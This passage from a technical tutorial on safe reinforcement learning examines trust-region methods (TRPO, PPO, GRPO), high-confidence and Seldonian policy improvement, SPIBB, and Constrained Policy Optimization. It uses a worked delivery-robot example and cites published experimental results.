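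Suppose the delivery robot starts at $p = 0.5$. The short route has a positive advantage, so raising $p$ increases the objective until $p = 0.6$, where the ratio is 1.2 for the short route and 0.8 for the long one. Raising $p$ further leaves the objective unchanged.

Suppose that one gradient step is too long and takes $p$ to 0.7. The objective is also flat there, so its gradient is zero and does not move $p$ back to 0.6. A KL penalty would pull the policy back, because the penalty keeps growing with distance from the old policy. In a neural network, the policy may drift further out, since samples from other states still change the shared parameters. Clipping does leave a gradient when the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, so if $p$ had dropped to 0.3, the objective would push it back up.

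*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because the new policy starts as a copy of the old one and every ratio is 1. The length of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate. PPO then takes many more steps on the same batch, so how far the policy moves depends heavily on the optimiser's settings.

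### What happened to the limits in training

Engstrom and colleagues measured how far policies moved on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human-like body learns to walk. They compared TRPO, PPO and PPO-M, a version of PPO without extras such as reward scaling and a declining learning rate. At regular intervals they recorded the mean KL divergence between successive policies and the largest probability ratio.

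TRPO kept its mean KL divergence at its limit of 0.07. Both versions of PPO also stayed within this limit, although neither has an explicit KL limit of its own. All three algorithms exceeded the ratio limit of 1.2. TRPO does not limit ratios, but PPO's objective is designed to discourage ratios this large. The average divergence can be small even when a single ratio is large. For example, if the probability of one action in a state rises from 0.1% to 1%, its ratio is 10, but the KL divergence in that state is only about 0.007.

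Engstrom and colleagues also used settings further from the theorem than those in the original TRPO experiments. They chose TRPO's limit by grid search, trying many values and keeping the best. This gave limits of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 on three tasks, compared with 0.01 in the original experiments. A limit of 0.13 allows action probabilities to change by up to 25% on average. Each update used 2,048 simulated steps, about one five-hundredth of the number used per update for the original hopping and walking robots.

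They then asked how much the limits contribute to the final reward, training at least 80 agents for each figure:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M (no extras) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms. On Humanoid, they raised TRPO's reward by 444, while switching between TRPO and PPO, with or without the extras, changed the reward by at most 224. PPO without clipping beat PPO-M on every task and roughly equalled full PPO on Humanoid. The version without clipping may have benefited from a search over more settings than PPO's. Even so, PPO's success can't safely be credited to clipping or the theory behind it.

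### Large steps and accurate values

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, dispute that trust regions explain the success of TRPO or PPO. They observe that TRPO maximises a linear function within a region with a curved boundary, so the solution always lies on the boundary. TRPO therefore attempts the largest step the limit allows, whereas they read the theory as recommending the smallest.

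"Smallest" is too strong, because a step of zero improves nothing. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's guaranteed gain was largest at a change of 0.25%. But TRPO first tries a far larger change, and its line search shortens the step only if the sampled surrogate fails to improve or the divergence exceeds the limit.

In a test on Hopper, Wang and colleagues compared standard PPO, which goes through each batch ten times, with a version that goes through it once. They also tested vanilla policy gradient, an older method that takes one ordinary gradient step per batch with no clipping or KL limit. Standard PPO earned the most reward, even though it repeatedly exceeded the ratio limit and the other two stayed within it.

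Their explanation is that the extra passes also train the value network, which predicts the return from each state. The algorithm uses these predictions to calculate advantages. To test this, Wang and colleagues left the policy step of vanilla policy gradient unchanged and trained its value network more often. With 50 or more value steps per batch, vanilla policy gradient matched PPO on three simulated robot tasks and beat it on two others, Ant and Humanoid. On Walker, a version of this method scored about 3,458 and PPO about 2,528, averaged over five runs that varied widely.

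PPO's average return also dropped on Walker and Ant after two million simulated steps, while the older method kept improving. A fall in the average means some runs got worse, so PPO did not improve monotonically on these tasks.

The comparison on Ant and Humanoid used PPO's default settings. PPO did much better on both when Wang and colleagues used larger mini-batches and only two passes through the data. They limit their claims to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, and accept that clipping lets an algorithm reuse each batch for several policy updates.

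Vanilla policy gradient stayed within the ratio limit on Hopper even though the algorithm does not enforce it, so its success does not show that large policy changes are harmless. The experiments are better evidence that accurate advantages matter. Theorem 1 assumes accurate advantages, and neither the KL limit nor clipping provides them.

### Trust regions in language-model training

Language model developers use PPO and its successors to train models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'. GRPO needs no value network, but it still clips probability ratios.

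*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (GPPO) describes many of these variants as ways to limit the distance between two policies. For a single sampled token, $|w - 1|$ is a rough estimate of total variation, up to a constant factor, but it can be misleading. With $\kappa = 0.2$, clipping allows a token's probability to rise from 1% to 1.2%, or from 80% to 96%, although the second change moves 80 times as much probability. DAPO, another variant, raises the upper limit on the ratio, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further. GPPO's preferred method weights each token's contribution by its old probability, so a rare token can change by a larger factor before clipping applies.

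The theorem in the GPPO paper covers a broad family of distance measures called f-divergences, which includes both total variation and KL divergence. If $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le D_f / C$ for some positive constant $C$, then

$$J(\pi') \ge L_{\pi}(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{C(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_f .$$

This is Theorem 1 with a different measure of distance. The paper concludes that a sufficiently small limit on any such divergence guarantees monotonic improvement, but the surrogate gain must also exceed the error term, which a limit on the divergence does not ensure. If the gain is known only to be zero or more, the limit only restricts how far the return can fall, as in Proposition 1.

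The bound also uses the largest divergence over all states, which here means every text the model might have produced so far. Solving the constrained problem directly would take too much computation, so the practical algorithm returns to clipping one sampled token at a time. It therefore has the same problem as PPO with policies that have already left the allowed range. The best version improved average scores over standard clipping by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding. These are final scores, so they cannot show whether the return fell from one update to the next.

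Another difficulty is that the model a company deploys may not be the one it trained. To save money, operators often prune a model, which removes some of its parts, or quantise it, which stores its weights with fewer digits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, extend the trust-region bound to policies altered in this way. Let $m$ be the bound's lower limit on improvement, averaged over random alterations, and let $v$ be an upper limit on the variance of the improvement. They prove that an update improves the altered policy with probability at least $1 - \beta$ if

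$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,v}\,.$$

For a probability of 95%, $m$ must be at least 4.4 times $\sqrt{v}$. This probability accounts only for which alteration occurs, not for errors in the training data or the estimated advantages. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of alterations is known, and $m$ still includes the penalty for the largest policy change in any state.

Their training algorithm, SPrPO, does not check this condition. It uses PPO's clipping and adds random noise inside the model during training, with less noise where the model is more sensitive. In place of $m$ it uses the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative and so cannot show that an update made the policy worse.

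The experiments measured how well the trained agents performed after being altered. With ordinary training, a small language model completed 57.0% of tasks on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but pruning a fifth of the channels in its feed-forward layers reduced this to 2.3%. Trained with SPrPO, the model completed 60.0% before pruning and 12.4% after. A drop this large is consistent with the theorem, which compares each pruned policy with the pruned version of the previous policy and does not limit the loss from pruning itself.

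## Can improvement be guaranteed with a stated confidence?

TRPO and PPO update a policy from samples without calculating how likely the samples are to be misleading. Another family of methods makes this calculation. These methods compare a new policy with a baseline, usually the policy already in use, and promise that

$$\Pr\left(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})\right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

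The designer chooses $\delta$, typically 0.05, which gives 95% confidence. If the data do not support a change, the baseline stays in use.

The probability describes how the method performs over many datasets. With $\delta = 0.05$, a method applied to 1,000 independent datasets would adopt a policy worse than the baseline at most about 50 times. The share of adopted policies that are worse can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 900 of the datasets produce a worse candidate and 45 of these candidates pass by luck, while 50 of the 100 better candidates pass. Then 45 of the 95 adopted policies are worse than the baseline.

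### Test runs on the delivery robot

Suppose the robot's baseline is to always take the long route, with a known expected return of 5.994. Engineers try out a new policy and measure a mean return of 6.2. Every return lies in a range of width $b = 10$. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean of $n$ independent runs exceeds the true expected return by no more than

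$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.387 after 1,000 runs. The lower bound on the return is then 5.813, so the engineers keep the baseline. If the mean is still 6.2 after 4,000 runs, the margin is 0.194 and the lower bound is 6.006, so they can deploy the new policy. With the same mean, they could deploy it from about 3,530 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns and ignores how much they vary within it. A policy with an expected return of 6.2 takes the short route on about 6% of deliveries, and its returns have a variance of only about 1. An empirical Bernstein bound takes the measured variance $s^2$ into account. Its margin is

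$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

which comes to 0.172 after 1,000 runs, small enough to deploy. The engineers must choose between the two bounds before they see the results, because picking the more favourable one afterwards raises the chance of error.

With few runs, the second term, which depends on the range, is too large for the bound to be useful. For the robot, that term is 0.87 after 100 runs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which trains policies from recorded data, reports the same problem with a bound on expected cost, where the range term dominates with 100 test episodes, however low the observed costs are.

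Test runs suit a buyer who cannot inspect a policy's inner workings. *CORE-RL* (2026) proposes certificates based on such runs for vendor-supplied policies, with a lower bound on the average of each performance measure under specified operating conditions. But the new policy must act to be tested, and a bad one may do damage before the engineers reject it.

### High Confidence Policy Improvement

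*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this with a five-step method that tests the new policy on records of an old one.

1. Split the recorded episodes, with one fifth for training and four fifths for testing.
2. Use the training data to choose a single candidate policy. The search favours policies with a high predicted return that also look likely to pass the test.
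3. Estimate the candidate's return from the test data, by giving more weight to episodes that the candidate would have produced more often.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that return.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's return. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The split keeps the test's error rate within $\delta$. If the method tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either, its error rate could reach $2\delta$, and a real search compares far more than two. Instead of splitting the data, the method could divide $\delta$ by the number of comparisons, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) does in a proof using Hoeffding's inequality. If the robot's engineers tested 100 candidates with 4,000 runs each, the margin would grow from 0.194 to 0.308, and a mean of 6.2 would no longer be enough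 to pass.

The weight in step 3 is the product of the probability ratios $w$ that TRPO also uses, one for each action in the episode. An episode with return $R$ therefore counts as

$$X = R \prod_{t} w_t .$$

The average of $X$ is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take. A robot that has always taken the long route has no records of the short one, so its data can't justify switching to it.

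In long episodes the product varies widely. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, about 50 after 100 steps and about 330 million after 500. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with episode length.

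Thomas and colleagues reduce the effect of very large weighted returns by capping each one at a value $c$. Returns are never negative in their method, so a cap can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. They apply the empirical Bernstein bound with $c$ in place of the range. They also tried a t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. Both usually need less data but rely on approximations that may be false, so Thomas and colleagues call these versions "semi-safe".

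On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the exact bound supported an improvement after 900 episodes. A search that stayed closer to the initial policy reduced this to 400. With the bootstrap, a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive needed as few as 50 episodes. On a small grid world, Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration made no changes during the experiment.

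These tasks are modest, but the approach has spread. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends checking policies with confidence intervals of this kind before deployment, and notes that evaluating a given policy takes less data than finding the best one. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the idea to buses that can leave their fixed route. It learns a lower bound on performance from operating records and trains the policy to maximise that bound.

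### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid products of ratios. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the dataset. Where the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the best action whose count reaches $N$, according to a model estimated from the data.

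Suppose the robot can wait, dash or turn back at the road crossing, and the baseline chooses these actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the dataset contains too few dashes, the new policy still dashes 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it either waits or turns back, whichever has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

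$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - G .$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $G$ is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. A higher threshold shrinks the first term but makes the method copy the baseline more, which leaves less room for improvement.

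The main SPIBB experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, in which the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. It generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each. Ordinary offline learning, which relies on the estimated model everywhere, beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large dataset. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome made them look good. With SPIBB, the average return of even the worst 1% of policies matched or beat the baseline's, except when the threshold was low and the datasets had only ten episodes.

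The theorem does not explain this success. Laroche and colleagues used a threshold of 20 in one version of the experiment. With that threshold and 95% confidence, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 128, although returns in this grid cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action the method is free to change. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give a sharper bound from later work, which lowers the figure to roughly 13 million. They note that researchers usually set the threshold by hand because the theoretical sample sizes are too large.

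Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of similarity between states. Ordinary deep learning produced policies much worse than the baseline, while SPIBB with a threshold of 8 or more improved on the baseline in both the average and the worst 10% of results. The theorem covers only problems with a finite number of states and exact counts, so this result is purely experimental.

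Later work has tried to relax these requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the baseline is unknown and must be estimated from the data. Engelen and colleagues pool records from states that share an unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on any icy square, and report that their techniques cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that keep collecting data and learn a model of their environment. Its algorithm matched or beat PPO on a set of 57 Atari games, though game scores do not test the guarantee.

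### Applying the test to harm

A robot with an expected return of 6.2 has a 0.39% chance of a fall on each delivery, nearly four times the baseline's 0.1%. The test on returns approves it all the same. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user choose what the test measures. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if the solution $\theta$ that it returns satisfies

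$$\Pr\left(g(\theta) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $g$ is any measure of undesirable behaviour that the user defines, with positive values counting as unacceptable. High Confidence Policy Improvement and SPIBB are special cases in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in return.

As before, one part of the data selects a candidate, and the other part gives an upper confidence bound on $g$. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns no solution. In the reinforcement learning version, $g$ is the increase in expected harm over the initial policy. If harm means falls and the initial policy takes the long route, any use of the short route makes $g$ positive, so the algorithm should almost always leave the robot's policy unchanged.

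Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal and harm is defined as low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues call it "quasi-Seldonian" because it used approximate bounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and test to language models.

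The framework also allows a fixed limit, such as a fall rate below 1%. For the robot with a true rate of 0.39%, confirming this at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 40,000 test runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, can confirm it with 1,000 runs if no more than four end in a fall. The robot would still fall about four times during that test. *Certified Safety Curation* uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget.

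*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a weaker guarantee that wastes less data. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and an untested optimised policy, and caps how much more likely any action can become than it was under the safe policy. It uses data from the safe policy to set the cap, raising it step by step and stopping before the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, exceeds the user's limit.

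The resulting guarantee holds on average over datasets, apart from an error term that depends on how much the cap changes when one data point changes. An average risk of 1% could mean a risk of 0.5% with most datasets and 5% with a few, whereas a bound with confidence $1-\delta$ limits how often the bad cases occur. But when Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers, a high-confidence method discarded more true claims than a related method of theirs that controls the average risk.

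### Repeated tests, changing environments and unsafe baselines

Each confidence statement covers one decision. The 2015 paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper bound on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds at $\delta = 0.05$. Keeping the bound at 5% over 20 rounds would need $\delta = 0.0025$ in each round, which doubles the robot's required test runs to about 7,060 per round.

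The repeated version of the 2015 method also reuses old test data. Because earlier test results influence which candidates come later, the formal guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. The reuse did little harm in the experiments, with error rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car and no errors on the other two tasks.

Like monotonic improvement, these guarantees assume that the environment doesn't change. If ice raised the risk on the short route to 50%, the policy that passed the test would be worse than the baseline. *InvEvolve* (2026), which designs rules for restocking inventory, requires the lower bound on a new rule's performance to exceed the current rule's performance by a margin that allows for differences between past records and future conditions. This method works only if the margin is at least as large as the actual mismatch.

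Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and guarantees no specific level of safety. Because SPIBB copies rare actions, it can preserve dangerous ones, as it did with the robot's dashes across the road. Laroche and colleagues tried a variant that can lower the probability of rare actions but not raise it. This variant usually performed better but has no proof of improvement. Galesloot and colleagues instead estimate each action's worst-case risk from the dataset and block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

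## How does Constrained Policy Optimization keep costs near a limit?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) builds the cost limit into each policy update, so every policy the agent adopts during training should exceed the limit only slightly, if at all. A Seldonian algorithm instead chooses a candidate policy first and then tests whether it keeps harm within a limit. Achiam and colleagues derived CPO by applying a bound like the one behind TRPO to both reward and cost.

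### Constrained Markov decision processes

CPO works in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with a limit $d_i$. A policy's expected cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is its expected return with the cost $c_i$ in place of the reward. A policy is feasible if $J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

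For the delivery robot, give each fall a cost of 1 and set the limit at 0.02 falls per delivery. A policy is feasible if $0.001 + 0.049p \le 0.02$, or $p \le 19/49 \approx 0.388$. The expected return rises with $p$, so the best feasible policy takes the short route on 38.8% of deliveries and has an expected return of about 7.35.

This policy has to be random, because always taking the long route earns only 5.994 and always taking the short route breaks the limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with $M$ limits has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to mix two actions in at most one state.

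If the model is small and fully known, linear programming finds the optimal policy. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem is to maximise one weighted sum while keeping another below $d$. The numbers must also be consistent with the model:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = P(s_0 = s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

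The agent can visit a state only by starting there or arriving there from an earlier step. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the share of visits to that state on which the agent takes that action. This method needs every transition probability and a separate variable for each pair of state and action, so it can't be used for a walking robot.

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that costs need their own limits because measures based on a single reward, including monotonic improvement, mix up the task with the safety requirement. When the product being assembled changes, the old reward is of little use, but a cost for striking a person still applies. He also points out that harm usually has a level below which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. A limit can express this, while a weighted sum of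 reward and harm has no standard way to do so.

### A bound on the change in cost

Like rewards, costs have advantages. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with the policy's average action there. The surrogate cost of a new policy $\pi'$ uses the states that the old policy visits:

$$L_{\pi}^{C}(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a).$$

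The true cost has the same form, but with the new policy's visits $\rho_{\pi'}$ in place of $\rho_{\pi}$. Achiam and colleagues bound the difference in three steps.

1. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The surrogate's error is then at most $\varepsilon_C$ times $\sum_s |\rho_{\pi'}(s) - \rho_{\pi}(s)|$, the total change in visits.
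2. If the total variation between the policies in a state is $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the probabilities of the next states change by at most $2D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ in total. The old policy's discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each change takes effect one step later, which adds a factor of $\gamma$, and can alter all later visits, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total change in visits is therefore at most $\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the average total variation.
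3. The average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies.

Together these give

$$J_C(\pi') \le L_{\pi}^{C}(\pi') + K_C\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}, \qquad K_C = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same argument gives a lower bound on the return, with a coefficient $K$ that contains reward advantages. Unlike TRPO's Theorem 1, this bound averages the policy change over visited states, so the agent can estimate it from its own data. $\varepsilon_C$ still contains a maximum over states.

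### An exact update and a practical one

The two bounds lead directly to an update that keeps both promises exactly:

$$\max_{\pi'}\; L_{\pi}(\pi') - K\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\pi}^{C}(\pi') + K_C\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}} \le d .$$

The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the true cost, so the new policy cannot exceed the limit. As in TRPO's theorem, the old policy is always a candidate and its penalty is zero, so the return cannot fall either. The update therefore always has a solution if the first policy is feasible.

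Achiam and colleagues do not use this update because they expect its steps to be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, advantages lie between −1 and 1, and $K$ is set from the largest possible expected advantage, which is 1, the agent would never change its first policy. A policy change with an average total variation of $v$ could raise the surrogate return by at most $200v$, but the penalty would be at least $19{,}800v$.

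CPO drops the penalties and limits the KL divergence instead:

$$\max_{\pi'}\; L_{\pi}(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\pi}^{C}(\pi') \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta .$$

This is TRPO's update with a cost limit added, and both promises become approximate. The return can fall, within the bound of Proposition 1. Proposition 2 gives the matching result for cost, which follows from putting $L_{\pi}^{C} \le d$ and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta$ into the upper bound:

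$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the road-crossing example, a policy can exceed the limit even if every estimate is exact. Suppose that dashing across raises the chance of a fall on the short route from 5% to 45%, which is why it lowers that route's expected return from 9.5 to 5.5. The current policy takes the short route on 20% of deliveries and dashes on 5% of its crossings, so its probability of a fall is 1.48%. An update raises these rates to 24% and 8%, with an average KL divergence of about 0.005. Without discounting, the surrogate predicts a fall rate of 1.996%, just inside the 2% limit. The actual rate is 2.044%, because the robot now reaches the crossing more often.

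### How the algorithm computes an update

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so CPO solves a simplified version of the problem. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the surrogate return and $b$ the gradient of the surrogate cost. Let $c = J_C(\pi) - d$ be the current excess, which is negative while the policy is within the limit. CPO makes the reward and cost linear and the KL divergence quadratic, with curvature $H$:

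$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta .$$

This problem has a dual, an equivalent problem with only one unknown for each constraint: $\lambda$ for the KL limit and $\nu$ for the cost limit. Once CPO has found both, the step is

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

The step follows the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient, so a larger $\nu$ gives more weight to reducing cost. With a single cost limit, a formula gives $\lambda$ and $\nu$ directly. CPO computes $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does.

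With $\delta = 0.01$, the quadratic KL limit lets the delivery robot's single parameter $p$ change by at most $\sqrt{0.02\,p(1-p)}$. From $p = 0.3$, $p can rise to about 0.365, where the robot's fall rate would be 1.89%. The cost limit therefore has no effect, so $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At the next update, the KL limit would allow $p$ to rise to 0.433, but the cost limit stops it at 0.388. $\nu$ is then 3.506/0.049, or about 71.6, which is the penalty per fall at which the two routes are equally attractive. With more parameters, the policy can keep improving after it reaches the cost limit, because the update can follow the constraint's boundary, as *CSPO* (2026) describes.

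Errors may carry the policy so far over the limit that no policy within the trust region is feasible. Suppose the robot has ended up at $p = 0.5$, with a fall rate of 2.55%. The KL limit lets it go down only to 0.429, where the rate is still 2.2%. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the KL limit allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b .$$

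This takes the robot to 0.429, and the next ordinary update brings it back to 0.388. Proposition 2 does not cover recovery steps, because it assumes the new policy solves the constrained problem.

After either kind of step, CPO runs a line search like TRPO's but also checks the estimated surrogate cost. This corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors in the data. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that CPO's bounds leave out the error from estimating advantages and expected costs from trial runs.

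To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues tighten the constraint by cost shaping, which replaces the cost $c$ with $c^{+} = c + \Delta$. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that keeps the expected total of $c^{+}$ within the limit also keeps the expected total of $c$ within it. In most of their experiments, being in an unsafe state costs 1, and $\Delta$ is based on the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A second neural network learns to predict this probability during training. Shaping can also give the agent a cost signal before it enters an unsafe state, while $c$ is still zero. The size of the margin depends on the network's predictions, and no theorem relates it to the excess that Proposition 2 allows.

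Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, say that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit because its estimates of cost advantages are noisy and the cost constraint affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit. They also describe CPO as guaranteeing that the policy satisfies its constraints as the amount of data goes to infinity. Proposition 2 gives a weaker guarantee, because it allows the cost to exceed the limit even when every estimate is exact, as happens in the road crossing.

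C-TRPO changes the measure of distance between policies. It adds a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as a policy's expected cost approaches the limit. Every policy within a finite distance of a safe policy is then also safe, so an exact version of the update would never break the limit. That version would need the true expected cost of each candidate policy, which the agent does not have, so the practical algorithm uses a surrogate. Like CPO, it has a recovery step for when the policy becomes unsafe.

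### How large an excess Proposition 2 allows

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C = 1$. The permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400 .$$

If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. Every policy satisfies the bound, even one that incurs the maximum cost at every step, so the proposition gives no information about safety in this case.

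The original CPO experiments by Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which make the bound looser still, with a permitted excess of about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon_C$. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot runs in a circle with a cost limit of 10. With costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules out some policies only if $\varepsilon_C$ is below about 0.034, meaning that the new policy's expected cost advantage is smaller than this in every state.

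Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C$ held at 1, limiting the excess to 5 requires a $\delta$ of about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, nearly 80,000 times smaller than the usual setting. Action probabilities could then change by only about 0.025 percentage points on average per update. Tangri and Calliess note that the bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1, unless $\delta$ shrinks to match. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the excess by about 100, and offsetting that increase would require a $\delta$ about 10,000 times smaller.

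Holding $\varepsilon_C$ at 1 is too pessimistic because $\varepsilon_C$ shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. As in the proof of TRPO's theorem, the new policy's expected advantage comes only from its differences from the old policy. If cost advantages lie between −1 and 1 and the KL divergence is $\delta$ in every state, then $\varepsilon_C$ is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$. The permitted excess becomes $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ rather than $\sqrt{\delta}$.

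| KL limit $\delta$ | Permitted excess with $\varepsilon_C = 1$ | Permitted excess if the policy changes equally in every state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 198 |
| 0.0001 | 140 | 2.0 |
| 0.00000013 | 5 | 0.003 |

CPO does not guarantee the smaller figures, because it limits only the average divergence, and $\varepsilon_C$ depends on the worst state. As with TRPO, an average limit of 0.01 still allows a very large change in a rarely visited state, which could bring $\varepsilon_C$ back to nearly 1. Cost advantages can also be far larger than 1. If an action traps the agent in an unsafe state for the rest of the episode, its cost advantage can approach 100.

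Like TRPO's bound, this one covers the worst case, so CPO can exceed its limits by much less than the bound allows. At the road crossing, the excess was less than 0.05 percentage points. But at the usual settings, Proposition 2 does not give engineers a useful worst-case figure.

### Lagrangian methods learn the price of cost

The main alternative to CPO is a Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It combines return and cost into one objective,

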